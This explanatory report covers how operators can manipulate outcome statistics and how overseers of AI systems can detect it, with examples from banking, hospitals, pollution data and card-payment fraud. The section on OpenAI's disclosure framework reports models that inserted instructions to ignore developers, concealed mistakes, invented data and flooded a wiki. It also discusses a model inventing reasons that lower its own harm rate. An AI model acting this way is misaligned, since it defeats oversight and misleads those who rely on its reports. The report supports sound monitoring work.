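An operator can make 150 harmful decisions a day look like 100, or otherwise acceptable, by changing any of the following.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the report |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the outcome | Wrongful refusals of less than $200 no longer count | If a third are that small, 150 becomes 100 |
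| Denominator | 500,000 address changes a day now count as decisions | 150 in 1,500,000 is one in 10,000 again |
| Timing | Staff leave a third of cases open until after the quarterly report | 150 becomes 100 this quarter, but the backlog has to keep growing |
| Unit reported on | The operator registers the system as two systems, each with half the customers | Each reports 75 a day, well below a limit of 130 |
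| Ease of complaining | A longer form cuts the share of victims who complain from 20% to 13% | 150 wrongful refusals bring the usual 20 complaints |

Most of these changes involve no false statement, and each could have a legitimate purpose. Merchants use similar methods to keep their dispute ratios within card networks' limits.

### When smoothing pays

An operator that cares only about money gains from smoothing when

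B > C + q·P

where B is the penalty it avoids, C is the cost of the smoothing, q is the chance that the overseer discovers it and P is the penalty for being caught. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, apply this reasoning to banks. It goes back to the economist Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s.

Suppose a count above 130 leads to a suspension that costs the operator $500,000, and staff can relabel a harmful decision as the customer's mistake at a cost of $1,000. On a day with 132 harmful decisions, relabelling two of them costs $2,000 and avoids the suspension. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the penalty would have to be at least about $10 million to make this unprofitable. On a day with 180, staff would have to relabel 50 decisions, which costs more and is easier to notice. Operators therefore have the strongest incentive to relabel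 when the count is just over a sharp limit.

Suppose the operator instead pays $10,000 for each harmful decision above 100. Relabelling two decisions then saves only $20,000, and a penalty of $360,000 is enough to deter it. But the operator can now gain a little on any day with more than 100 harmful decisions, so it may hide a few most of the time, and no particular count will look suspicious. Graded penalties therefore make each act of smoothing less profitable but harder to detect. They seem the better choice for an overseer who can audit the records. Some responses, such as suspension, can't be graded and will always need protection against smoothing near the limit.

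The timing of penalties also matters. Begley and colleagues point out that a bank short of capital saves money immediately by under-reporting its risk, while any penalty comes later, perhaps when raising capital is cheaper. An AI company that needs to raise money this month might make the same calculation, so a fine that would deter it in a good year may not be enough when it is short of money.

Tightening the limit after an improvement can also discourage operators from improving. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe how Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a sensible factory manager exceeded the plan only slightly. Similarly, if an overseer lowers the baseline as soon as the claims system improves from 100 harmful decisions a day to 80, the system's operator has a reason to stay at 100. The overseer could promise in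 advance to leave the baseline unchanged for a fixed period, such as a year, after any improvement, but a return to 100 during that period would not set off an alarm.

### Banks and hospitals under pressure

Begley and colleagues tested whether banks under-report risk when they have most to gain from it. They collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. Each bank used a model to estimate a daily loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. Days when losses exceed this estimate are called exceptions. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with an accurate model should average about 0.63 exceptions per quarter. A bank that takes bigger risks should report a bigger estimate, so taking more risk should not affect the number of exceptions.

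The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter overall, close to what accurate models would give, but the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. The analysis controlled for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter, so neither a permanently poor model nor a general market crash explains the result.

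A possible innocent explanation is that some banks were less prepared for the crisis than others, so they lost capital and their models failed at the same time. Begley and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones of the Basel test, which is at five exceptions in a year. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, whereas a bank that has just crossed the line already faces most of the extra scrutiny and has less to lose from another. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues argue that model quality is unlikely to change sharply at that point. Exceptions do cluster in time, so a bank with five recent ones is somewhat more likely to be in the middle of a bad spell, but an almost fivefold difference seems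 too large for that to be the whole explanation.

In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) found a similar pattern within loan syndicates, where several banks lend to the same borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk than their partners. Poor models could explain this only if their errors favoured the banks most in need of a low figure.

Bevan and Hood studied hospitals and ambulance services in England, where the government began publishing star ratings in 2001. Managers who missed important targets risked public embarrassment and dismissal. Reported performance improved greatly. The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004.

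In 2004–05 the official figures had 96% of emergency patients staying less than four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed reported this. Some of the improvement was probably real, because the survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, and the National Audit Office found that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied. But some hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff could see them within four hours. Others met a target for finding emergency patients a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

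Not every discrepancy was deliberate. Many hospitals had old computer systems, the rules did not always make clear when timing should start, and patients may misremember how long they waited. Auditors who spot-checked 41 health-service organisations found reporting errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at only three. Nobody audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not determine how much of the improvement was genuine. They mention the suspicion that the government preferred not to check because it too benefited from good figures. An overseer of AI could have the same conflict of interest, for instance if it has publicly promised that a system is safe.

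### Bunching just inside a limit

English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. If nobody alters the records, the number of responses should decline fairly smoothly as times get longer. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it. Bevan and Hood report that a government inspectorate found evidence of "corrected" response times at a third of ambulance services. Hurrying to meet the deadline could explain some of the responses just inside it, but not times that staff changed afterwards.

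Company accounts have a similar pattern around zero profit. In *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, Burgstahler and Dichev (1997) found unusually few companies with small losses and unusually many with small profits. They also found unusually few with small falls in earnings and unusually many with small rises. They concluded that companies manage their reported earnings to avoid showing a loss or a fall.

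Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, disputed the evidence for this. They estimated each company's discretionary accruals, the part of its earnings that depends on managers' accounting judgements. If managers were using these accruals to turn small losses into small profits, companies with small profits should have had higher discretionary accruals than companies with small losses, but both groups had high ones. The break at zero also remained among companies whose discretionary accruals had lowered their earnings.

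Dechow and colleagues suggest several innocent explanations for the break at zero. Managers and employees may work harder when a profit is within reach, and stock exchanges' listing rules may favour profitable companies. Dividing earnings by a company's market value, as researchers often do, can also exaggerate the break. They acknowledge that their estimates might have failed to detect the manipulation. Degiannakis et al. later found no break at zero after removing the part of earnings that managers can influence. This supports Burgstahler and Dichev, but it again depends on identifying that part correctly. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) note that the break is larger where companies gain more from meeting the benchmark, which fits both manipulation and genuine effort. The excess of small profits is well established, but researchers cannot tell from it how many of the companies altered only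 their accounts.

Air quality is a better test because officials cannot control it precisely. *Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) examined the daily pollution readings that 113 Chinese cities reported from 2001 to 2010. A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if its air pollution index was 100 or lower. In the later years of that period, a city received full marks for air quality in its annual assessment if at least 85% of its days were blue-sky days.

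The researchers looked for a sudden drop in the number of readings at the cut-off. They estimated how common readings were just below it (f⁻) and just above it (f⁺), and calculated

θ = ln(f⁺) − ln(f⁻)

If readings just above the cut-off are half as common as readings just below it, θ is ln(0.5), or about −0.69. A city that reports honestly should have a θ close to zero, because pollution levels vary continuously. In the readings for PM10, the airborne particles responsible for most failures, 61 cities (55%) had a significant drop, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. The researchers found no similar break when they repeated the test at arbitrary levels where a city had nothing to gain.

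A city can also close factories for a few days to reach its target. Ghanem and Zhang do not count this as manipulation, because it does reduce pollution. Closures could produce more days with readings somewhat below the cut-off, but the weather would still push some readings over it, so the distribution of readings should not break sharply there. Regulations let cities calculate a daily average for particles from only 12 hours of measurements, so a city could blame faulty equipment and discard its worst hours.

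The test misses some kinds of manipulation. If a city subtracted the same amount from every reading, the whole distribution would shift and no break would appear. Ghanem and Zhang therefore also compared 13 pairs of neighbouring cities on days with similar visibility and weather. Nine pairs had differences consistent with manipulation, mostly on clear days with little wind, when residents would find it hard to notice a slightly false reading. This comparison relies on the strong assumption that the two cities have the same true air quality in the same weather.

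### A bunching test for the claims system

An overseer could use the same idea on the hypothetical claims system. Suppose the true count averages 120 a day and the limit is 130. On three quarters of the days when the true count is 131 to 135, the operator relabels enough decisions to bring the reported count back within the limit. Over a year, the figures would look roughly like this.

| Harmful decisions in a day | Days expected from a Poisson distribution | Days reported |
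|---|---|---|
| 121–125 | 63 | 63 |
| 126–130 | 49 | 73 |
| 131–135 | 32 | 8 |
| 136–140 | 17 | 17 |

The overseer can restrict attention to the 81 days on either side of the limit. With an average of 120, each of these days has about a 61% chance of falling in the lower band, so the expected number there is 49. The standard deviation is

√(81 × 0.61 × 0.39) ≈ 4.4

The reported 73 is more than five standard deviations too high. The relabelling barely affects this calculation, because it lowers the reported average by only about 0.3 a day.

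The test needs a long record, because in a single month only about seven days would fall in the two bands, and all seven would be in the lower band by chance about 3% of the time. It also needs a true rate fairly close to the limit, because at the baseline of 100 only about two days a year would fall in these bands.

An innocent explanation for counts that bunch just below the limit is more plausible here than for air pollution. An operator with a live counter can stop the system when the count reaches 128 and have people decide the remaining claims, so the system really does less harm. To check, the overseer can compare the number of decisions the system made on those days with the usual million. If the system handled its normal load and the count still repeatedly stopped at 128, someone should examine the cases that staff relabelled.

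### Too little variation, other sources and audits

An operator that moves cases from busy days to quiet ones will report figures that are too steady. Suppose 30 daily counts average 100 with a standard deviation of only 5. The overseer can calculate

Σ(x − x̄)² / x̄ = 29 × 25 / 100 = 7.25

where x is each day's count and x̄ is their average. For independent Poisson counts this statistic averages 29, and it falls to 7.25 or below less than once in 50,000 months. Real counts normally vary even more than Poisson ones. But if the figure is a count of complaints and a small team processes about 100 of them every day, the report will be steady for an innocent reason. Recounting the complaints by the date they arrived would settle the question.

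Neither test can detect an operator that removes 10% of harmful decisions every day. To detect this, the overseer needs a source of information the operator does not control. *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report Air Pollution in China*, for example, describes an analysis that found significant differences between readings at local governments' stations in five large cities and those at US embassies and consulates.

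The most convincing comparison comes from China's automation of its air monitoring. Greenstone, He and colleagues compared reported pollution just before and just after the change, at 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities, according to the American Economic Association. Reported pollution rose when automatic monitoring began, but satellite measurements showed no change in the air, so worse air is not a plausible explanation. A difference in how the old and new instruments measured particles could explain some of the rise, but Greenstone and colleagues also found that more polluted cities under-reported more.

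Automated measurements can still be manipulated. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that police arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for sabotaging air-quality detectors, including by stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes. An AI operator could similarly distort its reported rate by sending its riskiest traffic through a channel that the classifier does not cover.

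For the claims system, an independent source might be a random survey of people whose claims it refused, or complaints to a public ombudsman. These will rarely match the operator's count, because they measure slightly different things, so the overseer should pay more attention to changes in the gap than to the gap itself. If the operator's count falls by a third while complaints to the ombudsman stay level, the reported improvement may not be real.

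Random audits can detect smoothing directly if the operator must record every case it removes from the count. If one in ten of those removals is improper, an auditor who checks 30 at random has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one. The auditor has to choose the cases and see the original files. Audits also make smoothing easier to deter. In the earlier example, raising the chance of discovery from 5% to 50% reduces the penalty needed from about $10 million to about $1 million.

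A lighter penalty for operators that report their own failures can also help, because operators will gradually learn to hide failures if they are punished as severely for reporting them. Some organisations will report failures even without this incentive. Bevan and Hood describe a London hospital trust, St George's, that twice drew attention to poor results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work on its own initiative.

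### What AI operators have to report

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports of serious incidents, but neither requires operators to publish outcome rates.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, usually the companies that develop them, to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life. Each provider writes its own monitoring plan, so it has considerable freedom over what to count. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, but within ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

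These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. The delay would last until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Separately, Article 55 has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025 to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

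California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so if the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected penalty for hiding one incident is at most $50,000.

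Incident reports would probably not reveal a rise from 100 wrongful refusals a day to 150, because each refusal looks like an ordinary mistake. The EU's list of high-risk systems mentions risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not claims, so a system that decides private insurance claims may not count as high-risk. EU law on medical devices, by contrast, requires manufacturers to report some rises in the frequency of incidents.

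### OpenAI's voluntary reports

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* a procedure for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Less than two weeks earlier, outsiders had published an incident that the company had not disclosed. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026).

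Fried and Sabin (2026) describe the procedure in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it and then assign it to one of three tracks.

| Track | Time to public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, usually a complex case involving other organisations | Longer |

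OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but security or legal obligations can delay the details. Employees who want to disclose a case and are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. The company says it will favour disclosure when it is unsure how significant an incident is.

OpenAI published six reports with the announcement. In one, an unreleased model had written summaries for its own later use and inserted instructions to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, models in training had tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data. An AI system that does this can also affect the rate by which people judge it. If the claims system writes the reason for each refusal and staff use those reasons to decide which refusals were wrongful, a model that invents good reasons will lower its own reported rate.

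The procedure provides useful detailed cases, but it cannot replace an outcome rate. Twenty-seven affected summaries could be many or few, depending on how many the model wrote and how many OpenAI searched. The number of reports also depends on how willing employees are to flag problems, so a company that publishes 20 incidents may be safer than one that publishes two. Penalising companies for the number they disclose would encourage them to look less carefully. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, calls the procedure a step in the right direction but notes that it "remains internal and voluntary" (ABC News, *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly*, 2026).

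### Who should produce the statistics

Operators have good reasons to calculate outcome rates themselves. They hold the full logs, know when they changed the model, and can produce a rate within minutes. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find misbehaviour from users' responses to it. An outsider would need access to people's conversations to do the same. Sending a million medical or financial decisions a day to a regulator would create a serious privacy risk, and the regulator might lack the staff to interpret them.

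The case for independent statistics is that an operator controls both what it looks for and what it reports. The wiki posts were on a public website, but outside researchers still had to bring them to public attention. However, outsiders see only the harms that leave a public trace or that people choose to tell them about, and they may learn of a problem months after the operator could have.

The operator could reasonably run the count while the overseer controls its rules. The overseer would set the definition and denominator, and after any approved change the operator would report figures under both the old and new rules for several months. The software would automatically send the daily total to the overseer before the operator's managers could revise it, and later corrections would appear as separate entries. Auditors could read a random sample of cases on the operator's premises, so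 private records would not have to leave. An independent survey of a few hundred people a month would give a rough check that the operator could not adjust.

These arrangements cost money, still depend on the operator's logs being complete, and would be excessive for an AI system that recommends films. But when a system can deny people medical treatment or income, an overseer who cannot audit the count should not treat a steady reported rate as strong evidence that the harm is steady.

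## Lessons from payment fraud

Card payments have two layers of monitoring. In the first, a classifier gives each transaction a risk score, and investigators examine some of the riskiest. The second monitors outcome rates. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard routinely track how often customers dispute each merchant's charges, and penalise merchants whose rate is too high.

Checking individual payments and tracking how many of a merchant's customers want their money back catch different kinds of fraud. If a thief uses a stolen card to buy five televisions at 3 a.m., the payment itself looks odd. If a company charges $300 for a worthless computer repair, the payment looks normal because the customer entered the card number. The fraud becomes visible when many customers later ask the banks that issued their cards to reverse the payments. If a bank agrees, it recovers the money from the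 merchant's bank, which recovers it from the merchant. This reversal is called a chargeback.

### The card networks' limits

For payments made without the physical card, such as online purchases, Visa (2025) calculates a monthly ratio:

(fraud reports + disputes) / settled transactions

Mastercard divides the chargebacks a merchant receives in one month by its transactions in the month before, according to its *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025). The earlier month is a sensible denominator because disputes arrive late. Suppose customers dispute 2% of sales, always a month after buying, and a merchant's sales double from 10,000 in May to 20,000 in June. June's 200 chargebacks are 2% of May's sales but only 1% of June's, so a same-month ratio would understate a fast-growing merchant's dispute rate.

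Mastercard keeps its chargeback limits in a separate manual, but payment companies reproduce them. Chase's *Mastercard Excessive Chargeback Merchant (ECM) Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) lists two tiers. Redo's *The Mastercard excessive chargeback program flags you at 100 chargebacks* (2026) compared three processors' versions of the rules in July 2026 and found they agreed on everything important. A merchant breaches a limit only if it reaches both the chargeback ratio and the minimum number of chargebacks.

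| Limit | Ratio | Minimum count per month | Monthly sales above which the ratio alone decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, for a merchant | 1.5% | 1,500 fraud reports and disputes | 100,000 |
| Visa, for a merchant's bank | 0.5% | 1,500 fraud reports and disputes | 300,000 |
| Mastercard, lower tier | 1.5% | 100 chargebacks | about 6,700 |
| Mastercard, upper tier | 3% | 300 chargebacks | 10,000 |

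The Visa figures apply to the United States, Canada, the EU and the Asia-Pacific region, where the merchant limit fell from 2.2% to 1.5% in April 2026. A bank's ratio covers all its merchants and has a second, more serious level at 0.7%.

The minimum counts keep small merchants from being flagged because of bad luck. A shop with 50 sales and one dispute has a rate of 2%, but a single dispute is almost no evidence of a problem. But a high minimum can miss merchants with high dispute rates. A merchant with 20,000 Visa sales and 1,000 disputes a month has a rate of 5% and is still below Visa's minimum. Mastercard would put a merchant with the same figures in its upper tier. Visa's limit for banks partly covers such merchants, because those 1,000 disputes still count towards the bank's total.

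Visa charges fees only after a second breach within 12 months, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*. An excessive merchant then incurs $8 for each further dispute or fraud report, which comes to at least $12,000 in a month when the merchant reaches the minimum of 1,500. Visa charges the merchant's bank, which may pass the cost on (TabaPay, *The Next Phase of Visa's VAMP initiative*). If the bank's own ratio exceeds 0.7%, the $8 fee applies to all its merchants with a ratio of 0.5% or more, so the bank has a reason to drop the merchants with the highest ratios.

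Mastercard's penalties depend on how long a merchant stays over the chargeback limit. In an example from J.P. Morgan's *MasterCard Excessive Chargeback Program Guide* (2019), a merchant pays nothing for its first month over the limit, $1,000 for the second and $2,000 for the third, when it also reaches the upper tier. The count resets only after three consecutive months below the limit, a rule that TabaPay's *Network Monitoring Programs* also gives. This seems a good design for any alarm triggered by a threshold, because a rate that hovers around the limit will often dip below it by chance.

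Losing its account is a much bigger threat to a dishonest merchant than these fees. Banks that close an account for excessive chargebacks or fraud must add the merchant to a shared database, and other banks routinely turn away merchants listed there.

### Two cases of manipulated dispute rates

In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, and the state of Florida sued Chargebacks911, a company that helps merchants fight chargebacks. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Statutory Relief* (2023) alleges that from 2013 to 2019 the company ran more than four million tiny payments through the accounts of over 30 merchants, under the pretext of a marketing promotion. The extra transactions lowered the dispute rate. Much of the evidence comes from internal documents. A staff manual gave the purpose as "to reduce or dilute the chargeback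 ratio", and one employee wrote that a client was using the service to get out of Visa's monitoring programme.

In a settlement, Chargebacks911 and its owners agreed to stop using such techniques, turn away certain high-risk clients and pay $150,000 in penalties and legal costs, according to the FTC. The company had earned more than $6 million from the service, so the payment alone would not have deterred it even if it had been certain to be caught. The restrictions on future business may have cost it more. In a separate criminal case in 2026, the owner of the payment company CB Surety pleaded guilty to a bank fraud conspiracy that involved the same kind of padding, Carson Now reported.

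A ratio based on money would be harder to dilute. Suppose a merchant makes 10,000 real sales of $50 and customers dispute 200 of them. Adding 10,000 sham payments of $2 halves the rate by count, from 2% to 1%, but lowers the rate by value only to 1.9%. One of the Visa programmes that the current one replaced measured fraud in dollars. However, a few large honest sales can outweigh many small frauds in a ratio by value, so it would be safer to calculate both.

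The second case concerns Nuvei, a Canadian payment processor. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that Nuvei processed more than $30 million for Reimage, which used fake virus warnings to scare people into buying computer repairs. By Nuvei's own records, Reimage's monthly chargeback rate exceeded 1% in 57 of the 60 months from 2018 to 2022, and was between 4% and 9% in many of them. The complaint says that Nuvei helped hide these rates by spreading the sales over several accounts and processors, a practice known as load balancing.

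Load balancing works because Mastercard's limits apply only to accounts with at least 100 chargebacks a month. A merchant with 6,000 sales and 300 chargebacks a month has a chargeback rate of 5%. If it divides them equally among four accounts, each account still has a 5% rate but only 75 chargebacks, which is below the minimum. In March and April 2021, Reimage's account with Nuvei went over Mastercard's limits, with 184 and then 112 chargebacks. According to the complaint, Reimage then moved much of its business to other processors and so avoided a third month over the limit, although the account's chargeback rate stayed high. The remedy is to add up the chargebacks from all accounts that belong to the same owner, but this is difficult when owners hide behind other names, as the FTC says Reimage's did.

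In January 2019 a Mastercard audit of Nuvei's clients flagged Reimage as a scam and at least 20 accounts for suspected load balancing. In early 2020 a Microsoft investigator bought Reimage's software on a computer that an antivirus scan had just found clean, and a Reimage agent claimed to find critical errors on the computer. Microsoft sent its report to Visa, which fined Nuvei €25,000. Nuvei deducted the fine from Reimage's sales proceeds and processed more than 115,000 further sales, worth over $9.5 million, until Reimage closed in 2023 after learning of the FTC's investigation. Several of Nuvei's risk staff had suggested dropping Reimage, but an executive who wanted its business overruled them. In September 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement under which Nuvei will pay $4.85 million towards refunds, stop load balancing and investigate clients with high chargeback rates.

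In both cases the merchant's side manipulated what it controlled. It could not delete disputes, because customers file them with their own banks, but it could add transactions, open accounts and give refunds early. Nuvei advised Reimage to refund unhappy customers before their complaints became chargebacks, and Visa's ratio leaves out some disputes that merchants settle early. Early refunds are good for the customers who get them, but they let a dishonest merchant pay off those who complain and keep everyone else's money. An overseer of AI could collect complaints directly from the people affected, as banks do.

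### Comparing an account with its peers and its past

A merchant whose dispute rate rises from 0.1% to 1.4% stays below the card networks' limits, even though something has clearly changed. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) describes two comparisons that can catch such changes without confirmed examples of fraud.

Peer-group analysis compares an account with others that used to behave like it. The overseer picks the accounts whose past behaviour was most similar and follows them forward together. An account becomes suspicious when it moves away from its group, which we can measure with

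z = (account's value − peer average) / peer standard deviation

Suppose an airline goes bankrupt and a travel agency's dispute rate rises from 0.5% to 1.2%. If its peers now average 1.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the agency is only 0.5 standard deviations above the average (z = 0.5), so it is behaving like the others. Another merchant's rate rises from 0.5% to 0.9% while its peers stay at 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Its z is 4, which is worth checking even though 0.9% is within every limit for merchants. Unlike ordinary risk adjustment, peer comparison accounts for changes in the environment that nobody has identified or measured.

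Break-point analysis compares an account's latest transactions with its own earlier ones. For example, if a cardholder's previous 20 purchases averaged $40, with a standard deviation of $15, and the latest four average $90, then

t = (90 − 40) / (15 × √(1/20 + 1/4)) ≈ 6.1

A sudden jump in spending would be very unlikely if the cardholder's habits had not changed, though the cardholder may be on holiday. As with any adaptive baseline, a thief who increases the spending gradually may escape notice, because the oldest purchases drop out of the comparison as new ones come in.

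Mastercard expects banks to make simpler versions of both comparisons. It recommends that they watch any merchant whose fraud exceeds the average for all the bank's merchants by 150% or more, and requires them to look for changes over time beyond normal seasonal variation. All of a bank's merchants make a crude peer group, since a travel agency will normally have more disputes than a grocer. But grouping merchants by their declared line of business depends on honest declarations, and the FTC says Reimage's was misleading.

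An overseer of AI could compare outcome rates among insurers that use automated claims systems, or among hospitals that use the same diagnostic tool. But if they all run the same underlying model, a faulty update could raise every rate at once, so that no system stands out from its peers. The peer group should therefore include some organisations that use a different model or human decision-makers.

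### Late labels

To measure fraud or train a classifier to recognise it, a bank needs labels, which are findings that particular payments were fraudulent or genuine. But investigators have time to check only a small number of alerts, and the labels for nearly all other payments arrive later, according to *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015).

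*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long a bank took to block cards after their first fraud in a real system. The bank had blocked only 1% of the affected cards within an hour, 30% within a day and a large majority within a week to ten days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time before the labels arrive the "blind period" and notes that fraudsters exploit it by making their payments statistically similar to legitimate ones.

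Recent days look better than they were because most of their fraud has not been reported yet. Overseers can correct for this by comparing each day's reports with those received for earlier days after the same delay. Suppose the invented AI system's harmful decisions were reported as quickly as card fraud. People would report 30 of a normal day's 100 harmful decisions within a day. If the true number rose to 150, they would report about 45, which is 2.7 standard deviations above normal. The overseer would have a useful warning after one day and near certainty after ten, provided people did not start reporting faster or slower.

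Fraud systems can combine early and late labels. The system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) trains one classifier on investigators' recent findings and another on labels that arrive later, then takes a weighted average of their scores. The recent findings help it keep up with new kinds of fraud, but they come only from payments that the system had flagged.

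### Selective labels and random checks

This selection is a more serious problem than delay. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), a delay that depends on neither the model's decision nor the true answer only makes an estimate out of date. If whether a label arrives depends on either, the estimate is biased, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

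Suppose a processor handles 100,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its classifier flags 2,000, and investigators check all of them. Fraudsters then learn what the classifier looks for and change their methods.

| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud among the 2,000 flagged payments | 600 | 400 |
| Fraud among the 98,000 other payments | 400 | 1,100 |
| Fraud rate among checked payments | 30% | 20% |
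| True fraud rate | 1% | 1.5% |

Fraud has risen by half, but the amount investigators find has fallen by a third. Anyone who relied on their findings would conclude that fraud was declining.

Investigators can correct the estimate by also checking a random sample of the payments that weren't flagged. Suppose they check 2,000 of the other 98,000 payments each day by asking the cardholders. They are checking one payment in 49, so each fraud they find counts as 49. They would find about 8 a day before the change and 22 after it. Adding the fraud among flagged payments gives estimates of about 1,000 frauds a day before the change and 1,500 after, which are correct on average. The standard errors are about 140 and 230, so one day's results before and after would differ by less than two standard errors, but a week's results would differ by about five.

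The checks do not all need the same probability. If π is the probability that investigators check a given payment, each fraud they find should count as 1/π, and the total is

estimated fraud = Σ 1/π, added up over every fraud found

Investigators check every flagged payment, so π is 1 for those. The formula works with any known, nonzero probabilities, so investigators can check doubtful payments more often than safe-looking ones. If 300 of the 400 missed frauds were among 8,000 payments with middling scores, checking 1,000 of those and 1,000 of the other 90,000 would reduce the standard error from about 140 to about 105.

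When harm is rare, it takes many random checks to find one harmful decision. At the hypothetical system's rates, even 2,000 checks a day would seldom find one that the classifier had missed.

Banks also get fraud labels from their customers. A cardholder who notices a strange charge will report it whether or not the classifier flagged it, so these later labels gradually correct the bias in the early ones. The correction is incomplete because some people rarely read their statements, as *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out.

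### How far the analogy goes

Payment fraud is unusually well suited to outcome-rate monitoring because the victim usually finds out, can get money back by complaining, and knows whether they authorised the payment. But some disputes are still hard to judge. Chargebacks911 advertised that more than 80% of people who file chargebacks do so on false grounds, though it had an interest in saying so. The FTC accused it of sending banks misleading screenshots to defeat customers' disputes. If banks accepted them, valid complaints would have been labelled as unfounded.

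Victims of some AI harms will notice and complain, as they do with payment fraud. If an AI agent buys something its user did not ask for, the user will see the charge and object. Other harms are less likely to be reported. Someone whose insurance claim is wrongly refused has a good reason to appeal, but may believe the system's explanation and give up. A patient who receives slightly wrong medical advice may never connect it with what happens later. If a chatbot helps a user plan a fraud, the user has no wish to report it, and the victim doesn't know that a chatbot was involved. For harms like the last two, complaints will not correct the bias in what a classifier flags. The overseer therefore needs random checks much more than a bank does, even though they cost more when harm is rare. An operator could also encourage complaints, for instance by paying people whose appeals succeed, but this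 would produce some false complaints.

A bank can also usually undo the harm by returning the money, so it is tolerable for the networks to count cases monthly and start with a warning or a small fee. The same timetable would be much too slow for a system that decides who receives urgent medical treatment.

Payment systems and AI systems are most alike in that both face opponents who adapt. Fraudsters study what gets flagged, and people who misuse an AI system can do the same by trying different requests. An AI system's own behaviour can adapt too. If its operator trains it on reviewers' verdicts and reviewers read only flagged decisions, training will discourage the harms that the classifier recognises but not the others. The count of confirmed harms would then fall even if the total did not. Random checks help in all these cases because nobody can predict which decisions will be checked.

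## Lessons from drug safety monitoring

Someone who has a heart attack while taking a painkiller usually cannot tell whether the drug caused it, because people of the same age have heart attacks without the drug. Drug regulators have worked on this problem for decades. They keep monitoring drugs after approval because the earlier trials are too small to reveal rare harms.

A combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, which the FDA licensed in 2005, illustrates how large a trial may need to be to detect a rare side effect. When one-year-olds receive the older pair of separate injections, about 4.4 in every 10,000 have a seizure between the seventh and tenth day. The combined vaccine roughly doubles that rate, according to *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures*. In a trial with 5,000 children in each group, researchers would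 expect about two seizures with the separate injections and four with the combined vaccine, a difference that could easily be chance. For the expected difference to reach three standard deviations, each group would need about 64,000 children.

### Reports without a count of users

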